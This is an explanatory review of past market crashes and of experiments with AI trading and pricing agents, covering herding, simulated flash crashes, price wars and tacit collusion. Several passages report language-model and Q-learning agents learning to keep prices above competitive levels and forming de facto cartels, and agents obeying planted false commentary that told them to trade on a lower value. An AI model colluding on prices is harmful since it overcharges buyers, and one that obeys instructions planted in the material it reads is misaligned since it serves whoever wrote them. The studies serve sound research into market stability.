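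On 19 October 1987 the Dow fell 22.6%. Kohli notes that portfolio insurance, the selling rule described earlier, then covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, and that a handful of institutions did much of the selling. The insured shares made up about 2% to 3% of an American market worth some $3 trillion. A presidential task force later reported that, under a typical formula, an investor would sell about 20% of their shares after a 10% fall in prices. If selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 5%, as assumed earlier, the feedback multiplier is only about 1.25 to 1.4.

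The insurers' rule alone is therefore too weak to explain the fall, unless their sales moved prices much more than usual or led other people to sell, and both probably happened. The task force estimated that, after the previous week's falls, the rule should have led the insurers to sell at least $12 billion of shares, but that they had sold less than $4 billion by the weekend. Anyone who understood the rule could see that more sales were coming and had a reason to sell first. When many investors follow the same rule and others can predict their sales, the rule can do more damage than those sales alone would. Unlike a flash crash, the fall didn't reverse within minutes, and the Dow took almost two years to regain its earlier peak.

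In August 2007, many quantitative funds, which choose shares by statistical formulas, lost money because they had bought much the same shares and bet against much the same others. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo reconstructed the episode by running a simple strategy of this kind on real prices. It lost 6.9% from 7 to 9 August and gained 5.9% on 10 August. For a fund that had borrowed heavily, the loss was several times larger. Yet the S&P 500 ended that week slightly higher than it began.

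Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund closed its positions in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses elsewhere, which pushed down the shares that similar funds owned and pushed up those they had bet against. The other funds then cut their positions too, which made the losses worse. The two economists inferred this from prices, without access to the funds' books, but the sudden rebound supports their explanation, because bad news about the companies would not have gone away in a day. Each fund could measure the risk of its own portfolio but could not tell how many other funds held similar ones. Because the funds sold some shares and bought back others, investors who looked only at the overall index could have missed the episode.

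Forced sales dominated the crypto crash of 10 October 2025. If a trader puts down $10 and borrows $90 to hold $100 of bitcoin, a 10% fall wipes out the deposit, so the exchange's software sells the bitcoin before the price falls that far. The sale lowers the price, which brings other borrowers closer to a forced sale. After President Trump announced an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of borrowed positions within a day, according to the data firm CoinGlass, affecting about 1.6 million traders. Bitcoin dropped from about $122,000 to below $105,000.

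News triggered that price drop, so it wasn't strictly a flash crash. It also involved very little prediction or strategy. Even an owner who was certain the price would recover had to add money in time to act on that belief.

### Thin markets and a faulty program

Prices can also jump suddenly. On 15 October 2014, between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. New York time, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and bounced back, with no news to explain it. A bond's yield falls when its price rises, so this was a flash crash in reverse. It happened in one of the most heavily traded markets in the world. Five American authorities investigated and found no single cause. Automated trading firms did more than half of the trading and stayed in the market throughout, but they protected themselves by offering to trade smaller amounts. Liquidity can therefore shrink dangerously even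 if no market maker leaves.

In sterling's flash crash on 7 October 2016, the pound lost about 9% against the dollar just after midnight in London and recovered most of it within minutes. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, found several causes, including the hour, when few experienced currency traders were at work. Another was a trading halt in sterling futures in Chicago. Some firms' programs used the futures price to set their own prices and stopped making offers without it. Programs that never trade with each other can still fail at the same time if they depend on the same source of data.

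Knight Capital's loss on 1 August 2012 came from a faulty software update, which makes it a different kind of event from the crashes it is often listed with. Knight, a large American market maker, had installed new software on only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained an obsolete function, which the new instructions accidentally switched on. The function kept sending orders because it could not detect when a customer's order was complete. In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades and lost over $460 million, according to the SEC.

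Other firms' programs were working as intended that morning, and Knight could have prevented the loss on its own by testing properly. No single firm could have prevented the losses in 1987 and 2007, because the danger came from how many others were following the same rule or holding the same shares.

### What carries over to AI agents

As of early December 2026, no regulator is publicly known to have attributed a market crash to AI agents. Warnings about these agents are based on older crashes and on simulations. In June 2026, according to Wang and Saxena, Democrats on a House of Representatives committee sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions about herding and correlated trading by AI agents. But Robinhood's agent accounts held $250 million in October, only about a sixteenth of what the fund company set out to sell in 2010.

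The 1987 crash is probably the closest parallel. An owner can tell an agent to sell if losses reach 15%, which is much the same kind of rule that portfolio insurers followed. In Kohli's simulation of the 2020 market fall, agents that managed 10% of the market and followed automatic risk rules made the fall about 8.6 percentage points deeper. That figure depends on the rules Kohli gave the agents, and real owners may choose more varied ones.

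The comparison with high-frequency traders is weaker because a language-model agent usually needs seconds to read, plan and place an order. The worst of the 2010 crash was over in less than five minutes, and the fastest programs acted within milliseconds. Such an agent would more likely have been in the position of the fund company or the small investors whose stop-loss orders were executed at absurd prices. This could change if owners let agents write or adjust faster programs.

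An agent that understands what it is doing might have done better in either position than the programs of 2010. It could have noticed that the price was collapsing and stopped selling, or recognised that Accenture was worth more than a cent and bought some shares. The programs could do neither because they followed fixed rules. But an agent that can foresee other investors' sales may also rush to sell before them.

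Like today's AI agents, earlier trading programs reacted to the news. In 2000 a fake press release cost the shareholders of Emulex, a technology company, $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, in part because trading programs were scanning headlines. A language model could in principle check such a story before acting, but when Wang and Saxena showed the Emulex release to three recent models, all three sold their entire holding.

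A shared foundation model combines features that occurred separately in the older cases. Owners who pick different brokers and write different instructions may not realise that their agents run on the same model, whereas the portfolio insurers of 1987 knew they were using a common formula and the funds of 2007 at least knew their own holdings. A faulty update to the model could cause an error like Knight's, but for thousands of owners at once. Kohli calculates that one compromised provider would do about 5.7 times as much damage at the current concentration of consumer AI use as it would in a market with many evenly matched providers.

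Finding the cause of a crash would also be harder. The regulators could state the fund company's selling rule in a sentence, but they still took almost five months to publish their findings. Outside researchers had less to work with. The CFTC closed academic access to the data after the first results from Kirilenko and colleagues came out, so they could not measure what high-frequency trading cost market makers. A language-model agent has no such selling rule to read, and Kohli cites research showing that the reasons these agents give for their trades are not reliably the real ones. Investigators would probably have to rerun the agents on the same news and prices, which they could do only if the provider had kept the model version used that day.

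## Do today's AI agents act alike, and do they deepen falls?

With no real crash to examine, researchers have studied AI agents in experiments. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) gave each agent its own piece of information and found that the language models followed the crowd less often than finance professionals did. Wang and Saxena gave almost all of their 400 agents the same information, and the agents crashed a simulated market in every run after a single false headline. The two findings are compatible because of this difference in information. Whether agents then deepen a fall depends on how they react to falling prices, which varies a lot between models.

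### How much do different models agree?

Agents may make the same trade because each has valued the share correctly. If a share worth $120 sells for $100, any sensible agent buys it, and the buying moves the price towards the share's value. Any agreement that the gap between price and value doesn't explain is more worrying.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) showed seven language models the same 64 trading situations, which differed in the gap between price and value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. For each model, they fitted a line that predicts its trade from the gap alone. If the line predicts a purchase of 10 shares and the model buys 14, the remainder is 4 shares. If two models' remainders rise and fall in the same situations, the models share a tendency that the gap doesn't explain.

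More capable models had more strongly correlated remainders. A pair's average general ability score and whether one company made both models together accounted for 48% or 58% of the differences in correlation between pairs, depending on the ability score used. Sharing a maker had no significant effect of its own, so choosing agents from different companies may add less variety than an owner expects. Ross and colleagues also calculated that averaging the remainders of any number of such models would leave a variance of at least 0.010, compared with 0.021 for one model. By the earlier formula for the effective number of decision-makers, even a large group of these models has only about as much variety as two independent traders.

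The finding about capability is somewhat tentative. Seven models form only 21 pairs, and a single unusual model affects six of them. If the weakest model, a small one from Meta, gave erratic answers, they would correlate poorly with any other model's. The remainders also include reasonable reactions to the price trend and the analysts' opinions, both of which every model received.

Kohli used this measurement to estimate how varied the opinions of AI wealth managers would be. For a very large number of clients, his formula for the effective number of decision-makers is

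n = 1 / [(1 − h)(c + (1 − c)H)]

Here c is the share of the variation in models' opinions that is common to all models, which Kohli set at 0.48 from the results of Ross and colleagues. H is the chance that two randomly chosen users have the same provider. One company had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use in September 2026, which makes H 0.66. The last term, h, is the share of an agent's opinion that comes from its client's own circumstances. With h at 0.4, millions of clients are only as varied as 2.0 independent investors. Spreading them over countless providers would raise that number only to 3.5.

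The figure of 2.0 is less precise than it looks, because it depends on h, which no one has measured. Elsewhere in the paper, Kohli tried values of h from 0.2 to 0.9, and over that range the formula gives 1.5 to 12 investors.

### Own information or the crowd?

Herding means following others instead of one's own information. Hansen and Lee tested for it with a game that the economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran in 2009 with 32 finance professionals in London. In the game, a share is worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. Eight traders take turns in random order, and each may buy one share, sell one or do nothing. Each trader has a private signal, with white suggesting 100 or blue suggesting 0, that is right 70% of the time. Everyone can see the earlier trades, and a computerised market maker adjusts the price after each one.

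In the first version, the market maker knows that every trader has a signal. The price starts at 50 and rises to 70 after one purchase, because the buyer probably saw white. If the next trader sees blue, the white and blue signals cancel out, so the share is worth 50 on average and selling at 70 is the right choice. The price already reflects what earlier trades revealed, so traders always do best to follow their own signals.

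In the second version, there is only a 15% chance that the share's value has changed. The market maker therefore assumes that most trades carry no information and moves the price very little. A trader who receives a signal, however, knows that the value has changed. After two purchases the price is only about 58, but a trader who sees blue and infers that the two buyers probably saw white values the share at about 69. So it is profitable to herd and buy despite the bad signal.

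Before each turn, Hansen and Lee asked every agent what it would do with either signal, as Cipriani and Guarino had asked the professionals. They averaged the results of four models:

| Version | Decision | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every trader has a signal | Buy on white, sell on blue | 46% | 61% |
| | Same trade on either signal | 19% | 9% |
| News is uncertain | Buy on white, sell on blue | 51% | 97% |
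| | Same trade on either signal | 12% | 0% |

In the remaining cases, they mostly chose not to trade on one or both signals. The models never herded in either version. When they made the same trade regardless of the signal, they always traded against the crowd.

However, the models avoided following the crowd partly because they mistakenly ignored earlier trades, as nearly two thirds of their explanations did. In one round, the price had fallen to 15.52 and an agent bought despite a blue signal. It reasoned that blue meant a 30% chance that the share was worth 100, and so a value of 30. But the low price was evidence that others had also seen blue, which made the share worth only about 7. In the second version, this mistake reduced the models' profits, since herding would have been profitable in 37% of their decisions.

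The models did herd when the prompt stated that following the herd was optimal. In the second version, they herded in 47% of decisions with this advice, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15. Hansen and Lee's abstract describes this as guiding agents to make profit-maximising decisions, but agents told to act as profit-seeking professional traders or robo-advisers behaved much as before. With the explicit advice, two models herded in 75% of decisions, while Amazon's Nova Pro never did. Outside a laboratory, nobody can tell an agent for certain when the crowd is right, though an owner who believes it usually is could write that into the agent's instructions.

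Another test showed how a quirk in one model could make many agents that run it err together. Hansen and Lee used red for the good signal and green for the bad one, the reverse of the usual association. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then bought on every bad signal and sold on every good one, although the instructions explained the colours. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected.

These results are reassuring about imitation, but not about agents that share the same information. Each trader received a separately drawn signal, so agents that followed their signals often made different trades. If all eight had received the same signal, following it would have produced eight identical orders without any herding. Hansen and Lee deliberately left that danger out of their study.

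### Thirty copies of one model

Agents that receive identical information don't always make the same choice, even if they run on the same model. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, the European Central Bank's Working Paper 3225, studied investors who must decide whether to take their money out of a fund. The fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom can leave early and receive 1 each. To raise that 1 in a hurry, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If W investors leave, each one who stays receives

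2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the fund's investments are doing. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody leaves, exactly 1 if 20 others leave and only 0.79 if 29 do. The best choice therefore depends on what the others choose. Below θ = 0.5 an investor does best to leave in any case, and above 0.77 to stay.

The researchers first gave the decision to 30 Q-learning programs, which practised for 500,000 rounds. The programs coordinated almost perfectly, all leaving when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was higher. The researchers then added default risk, so that an investor who stayed received the full return with probability θ and otherwise received nothing. The average payoff was the same, but the programs left far too often, even at values of θ where staying was best whatever the others did.

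The scoring rule explains why. In these programs each new result has a weight of 0.1, so a default cuts the score for staying by 10%. Suppose θ is 0.8, nobody leaves, and the score for staying has settled at its true average, 1.6. Five defaults in a row cut it to 0.94, below the guaranteed 1 from leaving. The chance of five in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but it will probably happen at some point in so many rounds. Leaving then has the higher score. Because the program experiments less and less as training goes on, it rarely stays again and rarely gets the good results that would correct the score. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, hot or cold. Slower learning delayed the effect but didn't remove it.

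They also gave the decision to 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning. Default risk had almost no effect on the copies' decisions, because they calculated the average payoff. But when the best choice depended on the other investors, their decisions differed. Some copies predicted that everyone would choose the best outcome for the group, so they stayed. Others predicted caution, or treated the other investors as equally likely to stay or leave, so they left. All the copies received the same text, and the researchers set the randomness of the model's answers to its minimum. The question had several defensible answers, and tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to change which one a copy chose.

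When each copy instead received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ, each decided to leave if its reading fell below a certain level, and expected the others to do the same. A regulator who examined only this reasoning would have found the agents nearly identical, but their decisions differed because their readings did. At θ = 0.55, 14 stayed and 16 left.

The experiment used only one language model, and each copy decided once whether to withdraw, without seeing anyone else do so. In a real run on a fund, investors can watch withdrawals build up. Seeing this might make the copies' predictions more alike and lead them all to withdraw.

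### One headline and 400 agents

Wang and Saxena first recorded how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash traded. Each model managed 300 shares and was given recent prices, its own profit or loss and, in half the cases, an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they were given the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all their shares.

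The models agreed strongly about the headline, but when prices fell without the report, they behaved very differently from one another. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% in five minutes and its shares were worth less than it had paid. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

The researchers then simulated an hour of trading in a share worth $100. Besides the agents, the market had value traders, who bought when the price was below $100 and sold when it was above. For every dollar the price fell below $100, they bought 80 shares a second. If someone sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the price has to fall about $2.50 before the value traders buy that many, and the simulated price did fall by 2.6%. Each agent copied one of the three models and made a decision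 every four minutes, the time that a popular agent design had needed. With 400 agents, the price fell on average to these levels below $100:

| Shock | No agents | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| Sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 2.6% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| Sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes | 9.2% | 9.2% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

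Wang and Saxena counted a fall of 5% or more as a flash crash. The headline caused one in every run with 400 agents, whichever model the agents were copies of. With DeepSeek agents, it caused one in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. The agents together held about as many shares as the seller in the second row, but they did more damage because they sold within a single four-minute cycle, faster than the value traders could buy.

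The third shock was about as large as the flash crash of 2010. DeepSeek agents almost doubled the fall, giving a feedback multiplier of 1.9. Gemini's multiplier was about 1.2 and Luna's was 1, meaning that Luna's agents added nothing to the fall. The 17.3% figure therefore describes one model's behavior, not AI agents in general. It is also uncertain because the researchers had only nine answers from the model for each market situation. When they redrew those answers at random, most results fell between 15.8% and 18.1%.

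Timing mattered more. When each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, the headline crashed the market in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% with 600. Real agents don't share a clock, so 13% is probably the more realistic figure for a market of 400 agents. Faster agents made falls worse. DeepSeek agents that decided every minute deepened the large fall to 35.9%, unless a rule outside the model halted their trading.

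True news also led to excessive selling. When the share really lost 8% of its value, 400 agents kept selling after the price had reached the new value, and pushed it 9.6% to 11.1% below that.

Ross and colleagues also built a simulated market, in which language models usually brought the price closer to the share's value. The value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90, while copies of one model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The price followed the value more closely as the model replaced more of the random traders. But every agent in this market received an estimate of the share's value. Wang and Saxena's agents saw only prices and their own gains or losses, so a falling price was the main evidence they had.

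The benefit disappeared when the researchers added false commentary. In every round, each agent read eight comments claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower figure. In a market with only agents, the price was on average five to seven times as far from the true value as with random traders alone. The agents often sold the share when it was cheap, whereas before they had bought it. Only 42% of the trades by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, moved the price in the right direction. The test partly measures obedience, since the comments contained an instruction as well as a claim.

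Ross and colleagues conclude that more capable models can be riskier for a market. In their first experiment, more capable models agreed more with one another. But each market in their second experiment contained only copies of a single model, so it could not show whether agreement between different models makes prices less stable.

### Shared opinions or shared selling rules?

Kohli's simulation follows falls over days instead of minutes. Half of his agents reduce their holdings when volatility rises, and 30% of all his agents cut theirs by half after a 15% loss. Their opinions about each share come from a formula, not a language model.

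In the worst 1% of five-day periods, agents managing 1% of the market lowered prices by at least 0.62%. Agents managing 5% lowered them by at least 1.41%, and agents managing 15% by at least 2.16%. Tripling the agents' share from 5% to 15% increased the drop by only about half.

Kohli compared the agents with older robo-advisers that had the same opinions, to separate the effect of automation from that of opinions. The robo-advisers reviewed each client every 21 trading days, on different days for different clients, while the agents checked every client daily and traded immediately. The agents' worst falls were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the robo-advisers'. The size of this difference is uncertain because there were only three runs per setting, but larger falls make sense because the robo-advisers' staggered reviews spread out the selling.

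Reliance on one provider did not deepen falls in the whole market. When agents acted strongly on their opinions, the worst falls were smaller with a single model provider (1.44%) than with independent opinions (2.05%). Kohli's explanation depends on price impact growing more slowly than order size. Agents that share opinions buy large amounts of some shares and sell large amounts of others. When their risk rules then make them sell everything, the extra sales of a share they have already been selling heavily move its price less than the same sales would in a calm market. When Kohli instead assumed that price impact grows in proportion to order size, the effect of concentration was no longer distinguishable from zero.

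Sharing a model matters much more when the model makes an error. Kohli made agents too pessimistic for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when the error affected only the largest provider, which had 80% of the agents, and by 0.19% when it affected only one of ten equal providers. When the error affected every provider, the market fell by about 1.2%, whether it had one dominant provider or ten equal ones. Having several providers therefore protects against a fault in one model, but not against a false story that causes the same error in all of them.

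Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents made the 1998 fall 2.5 percentage points deeper and the 2011 fall 1.8 points deeper, much less than the 8.6 points for 2020. In 2008, however, they made the fall 1.5 points shallower. They sold early in that long decline and bought back as volatility eased, before prices reached their lowest point. The same rules can therefore deepen a sudden crash and make a slow one slightly shallower.

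### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the information the agents received. In Hansen and Lee's game they had separate signals, while in Wang and Saxena's market they all saw the same headline. In both experiments, the models relied heavily on the information they were given and gave little weight to what the price already reflected, so both results may reflect the same habit.

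Answers also vary only if the question leaves room for disagreement. DeepSeek's R1 gave different answers about the fund because the best choice depended on unknown beliefs. The right response to a report of an accounting investigation seems obvious, and DeepSeek's newer model sold every time. More ambiguous news divided the models. When Wang and Saxena showed them a slightly reworded version of the false 2013 report of explosions at the White House, DeepSeek and Gemini almost always sold. Luna nearly always held, usually explaining that the report needed confirmation.

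Instructions affect agents' behavior most when the task leaves something open. Hansen and Lee's investor profiles changed almost nothing, probably because the game stated the odds and payoffs. Wang and Saxena gave their agents five investing styles, from a cautious retiree to a trader who follows price trends, and DeepSeek then sold in response to the headline 67% of the time, down from 100%. With these mixed styles, 200 agents crashed the market in only 4% of runs, though 400 still did so every time. But Luna, which had never sold because of a falling price, did so when given the trend-following style, and 400 Luna agents with mixed styles deepened the large fall from 9.2% to 12.7%.

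The software around a model can affect trading more than the model's forecasts do. Kohli's agents sell when a rule requires it, even if their model's forecast is optimistic, which is why he finds that the choice of model hardly affects falls in the whole market. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the model itself decided each sale, so they find that the choice of model can nearly double the fall of a single share.

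### What simulated markets leave out

All of these simulated markets depend on an assumption about who buys when agents sell. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the value traders never run out of money or become too afraid to buy. With half as many of them, the large sale alone lowered the price by 18.4%, and DeepSeek agents deepened the fall to 31.6%. With twice as many, the falls were 4.6% and 8.6%. The main unknown in a real crash is how many such buyers there are, and we can't learn that from a simulation.

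Other traders would also adapt. If agents regularly sold too much after bad news, patient investors could profit by keeping cash ready to buy from them, which would make the falls smaller, but faster traders could profit by selling first, which would make the falls larger. Neither response can develop in the simulations, because the agents and the traders around them follow fixed habits. The models also change, and none of the experiments used the strongest ones of late 2026. Luna's caution about unconfirmed reports shows how much behaviour can vary even among models available at the same time.

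The simulated agents are also much richer than typical real ones. Wang and Saxena compare 1,500 agents, enough to crash a market five times as deep as their main one, with about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts. But each simulated agent holds $30,000 in a single stock, while the average Robinhood agent account held about $1,700 in total. Together, the 1,500 agents would hold $45 million, nearly a fifth of all the money in Robinhood's agent accounts in October 2026. Matching even the 400 agents in the main experiment would take about 7,000 average accounts, with all their money in the same thinly traded stock.

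## Do competing AI agents undercut each other to ruin, or learn to keep profits high?

Sellers can harm a market slowly through the prices they set, as well as suddenly in a crash. In experiments, some AI sellers undercut one another until most of them were bankrupt, while others learned to keep prices well above the competitive level without agreeing to. The outcome seems to depend on whether sellers can survive a price war long enough to learn from it, and on the habits and instructions they start with.

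### Five shops and 365 days

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) sets up a market called The Crash, in which five firms, each run by a language model, sell the same good for 365 simulated days. Each firm starts with $500 and pays $1 for each unit it stocks, plus $2 a day in overheads. Every day it sees some rivals' prices from the day before and its own last three days of trading, then sets a price and orders stock. About 30 customers arrive daily, and each buys from the cheapest of a few randomly chosen firms. A firm whose cash drops below zero closes for good.

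When each customer compared three firms, the three models that ran the shops produced very different markets:

| Model running all five firms | Bankruptcy rate | Final price as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.87 | 3.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.67 | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00 | 1.94 |

The researchers ran each setting only three times, so these rates mean that 13, 10 and 0 firms out of 15 failed. Gemini's firms cut prices below cost, and the two that survived later charged more than three times cost. With only two survivors across three markets, at least one market lost every seller. Buyers briefly got bargains, then either paid far more than before or had no seller left.

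The rules of this market make undercutting hard to resist. If all five firms charge different prices, simple counting gives the average number of customers each gets per day:

| Firms each customer compares | Cheapest firm | Second | Third | Fourth | Dearest firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When each customer compares three firms and buys from the cheapest, the two most expensive firms sell nothing. They have to cut their prices, which leaves other firms without customers. This explains why collapse became more likely as each customer compared more firms, a result that Karten and colleagues call counterintuitive. Sonnet's firms must have charged almost the same price or taken turns being cheap, because otherwise two of them would have run out of money.

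According to the paper's profit formula, each firm also pays a daily tax of 5% of its cash, so it can go broke much faster than a real shop would. A firm that earns nothing uses up its $500 in about 51 days, instead of 250 without the tax. The tax also stops a successful firm from saving enough to sit out a price war. The collapse is closer to an ordinary price war than to the flash crash of 2010, which Karten and colleagues compare it to, because it can take weeks and prices end up higher than they would be in a competitive market.

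### Firms that refuse to follow prices down

Karten and colleagues then replaced some of the five firms with stabilising firms. These ran on the same models but had instructions never to sell below cost, not to follow rivals' price cuts and to stock only what they expected to sell. They also reviewed their own best days before each decision.

When customers looked at only one firm, three stabilising firms out of five were enough to cut bankruptcies to three firms in 15 with Gemini and two in 15 with each of the other models. When customers compared three firms, bankruptcies with Gemini fell to one in 15 only when all five firms were stabilising. When customers compared all five, more than 65% of firms failed with every model, even when every firm was stabilising.

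The customer counts may explain this. If customers compare three firms, and two ordinary firms undercut three stabilising ones, a customer buys from a stabilising firm only when the sample contains all three of them, a one in ten chance. The stabilising firms then share three customers a day. At a price of $2, each earns $1 a day before paying $2 in overheads, so firms that refuse to undercut also go bankrupt. If customers see all five prices, a firm charging $1.50 takes every customer from four firms charging $1.60, and those four fail even though no firm has sold at a loss.

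When customers compared three firms, GPT-5.4's bankruptcy rate was 0.67 with no stabilising firms but above 0.80 with three of them. The stabilising firms may have failed in the way just described, or the difference may be chance, and three runs are too few to tell which.

Training worked better than instructions. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to keep the market healthy. Ordinary firms that competed with firms run by the trained model survived 68% of the time, up from 0% before training. But these trials lasted only 32 days, and the opponents were fixed copies of the untrained model, so they could not learn to exploit a rival that refused to cut its price.

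Every seller would like its rivals to be instructed to hold their prices whatever other firms do. If the five firms shared customers equally, each would need to charge about $1.33 to cover its stock and overheads. Prices in the stable markets ranged from $1.45 to $2.69, and the trained model settled near $2. Karten and colleagues rank models by an overall score that rewards stability, survival, profit and fraud detection, which they study in a separate market. The score doesn't include the price buyers pay, so a stable, profitable cartel would score well.

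### How two programs learn to keep prices high

Tacit collusion is when competitors hold back from competing and all profit from it, without any agreement or communication. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether Q-learning programs would learn to do this on their own. Two programs each sold a product that cost 1 to supply. Each could choose from 15 prices and remembered only the last round's prices.

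Their demand formula gives the following profits for every 1,000 potential customers, if we count prices in dollars:

| A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 (competitive) | $1.47 | $223 | $223 |
| $1.78 | $1.78 | $323 | $323 |
| $1.60 | $1.78 | $355 | $225 |
| $1.54 | $1.54 | $250 | $250 |
| $1.92 (monopoly) | $1.92 | $337 | $337 |

Suppose both programs charge $1.78, one of the prices they most often settled on. A can earn an extra $32 in one round by cutting its price to $1.60. If B never retaliated, A would keep the lower price, B would eventually cut its own, and both prices would fall towards $1.47. High prices can last only if a price cut leads to a loss later.

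Calvano and colleagues tested for this by forcing one trained program to cut its price for a single round. In the next round, its rival cut its own price by about 13%, to roughly $1.54, whether the first cut had been large or small. The first program then set its price just above its rival's. At these prices, the first program earns about $250 instead of $323, so it loses $73 after gaining $32 in the round before. Prices usually climbed back within five to seven rounds. The original cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

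On average, the two programs obtained 85% of the possible gain from collusion, where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. The figure was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. With two firms, it was still 76% when one had half the other's costs, although economists usually expect cost differences to make collusion harder.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because programs that have learned badly may also overcharge. Calvano and colleagues therefore tested whether the high prices depended on the threat of punishment, and found that they did. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot react to a price cut, priced almost competitively. So did programs that gave little weight to future profits, and so had little reason to avoid later punishment. When the weight on the next round's profit was reduced from 0.95 to 0.35, the gain was only 16%, and up to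 12 percentage points of that could have come from rounding to the nearest available price.

### Petrol stations and language models

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in about 2017. The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as how often a station changed its price and how quickly it responded to rivals. In the 2020 version of their study, margins rose by 9% on average after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. Where exactly two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did.

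This pattern is hard to explain if the software only helped stations understand their customers, because stations without competitors would then have gained too. The rise also took about a year to appear, as one would expect if the programs had to learn. The evidence is still indirect. Some stations may have been misclassified, and outsiders don't know how the software set prices.

Language models can reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put agents based on GPT-4 in a market much like that of Calvano and colleagues. Each agent saw past prices and profits and could leave notes for its next decision. Within a few hundred rounds, pairs of agents were charging more than the competitive price. Their written reasoning suggested that they were trying to avoid a price war. Small changes to the instructions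 affected prices. Agents told that a lower price usually sells more charged less, though still more than the competitive price. Neither version of the instructions asked the agents to collude.

Other experiments had similar results. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which firms run by language models divided markets between them without communicating, when they sold several goods and had a lasting memory. Karten and colleagues mention Vending-Bench Arena, a contest between AI-run vending businesses, in which leading models formed what amounted to price cartels.

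### Why some price wars end and others ruin everyone

The type of program can't fully explain whether agents undercut each other or collude. Karten and colleagues say that language models undercut each other while Q-learning programs collude, but the GPT-4 agents and the vending businesses are counterexamples. Customers' eagerness for the lowest price can't fully explain the difference either. When Calvano and colleagues made the two products identical, so that the cheaper seller took all the sales, their programs still obtained more than 77% of the gain from collusion.

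Bankruptcy probably explains much of the difference. The programs in Calvano and colleagues' market had no overheads and could not go out of business, so they could fight thousands of price wars and learn how much profit each one lost them. A firm in The Crash that spends its first two months in a price war goes bankrupt before it can use what it learned, so its restraint has to be there from the start, through its model's training or its instructions. This would also explain why replacing Gemini with Sonnet changed the result so much even though the market's rules stayed the same. One could test the idea by giving The Crash's firms unlimited credit and checking whether Gemini's firms eventually stop undercutting.

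Ruinous undercutting can also lead to high prices. Gemini's price wars drove competitors out, and the survivors then charged monopoly prices. No new firm could enter The Crash to undercut them. In a real market, a price of 3.42 times cost would attract newcomers, unless they expected the survivor to start another price war.

### Speculators who gain by trading less

In a financial market, colluding traders hold back on quantity. Suppose news that only two speculators have seen makes a $100 share worth $112, and every share they buy raises the price by one cent. Their profits depend on how much each buys:

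| A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | $108.00 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 300 | 300 | $106.00 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| 450 | 300 | $107.50 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

If each agent does the best it can against the other, both buy 400 shares. If both hold back and buy 300, each earns $200 more, but A could then earn a further $225 by buying 450. When both hold back, the price also moves only half of the way from $100 to the share's value of $112, instead of two thirds, so other investors trade at a less accurate price.

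*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which Q-learning programs are the speculators. In each round, the programs were given the value of a new asset and chose how much to trade, while noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to value, placed random orders. A market maker saw only the total of all orders and set the price. Each program had a record of the last round's price and value but never had access to its rival's trades. The programs learned to hold back their trading both when there was very little noise trading and when there was a great deal, though for different reasons.

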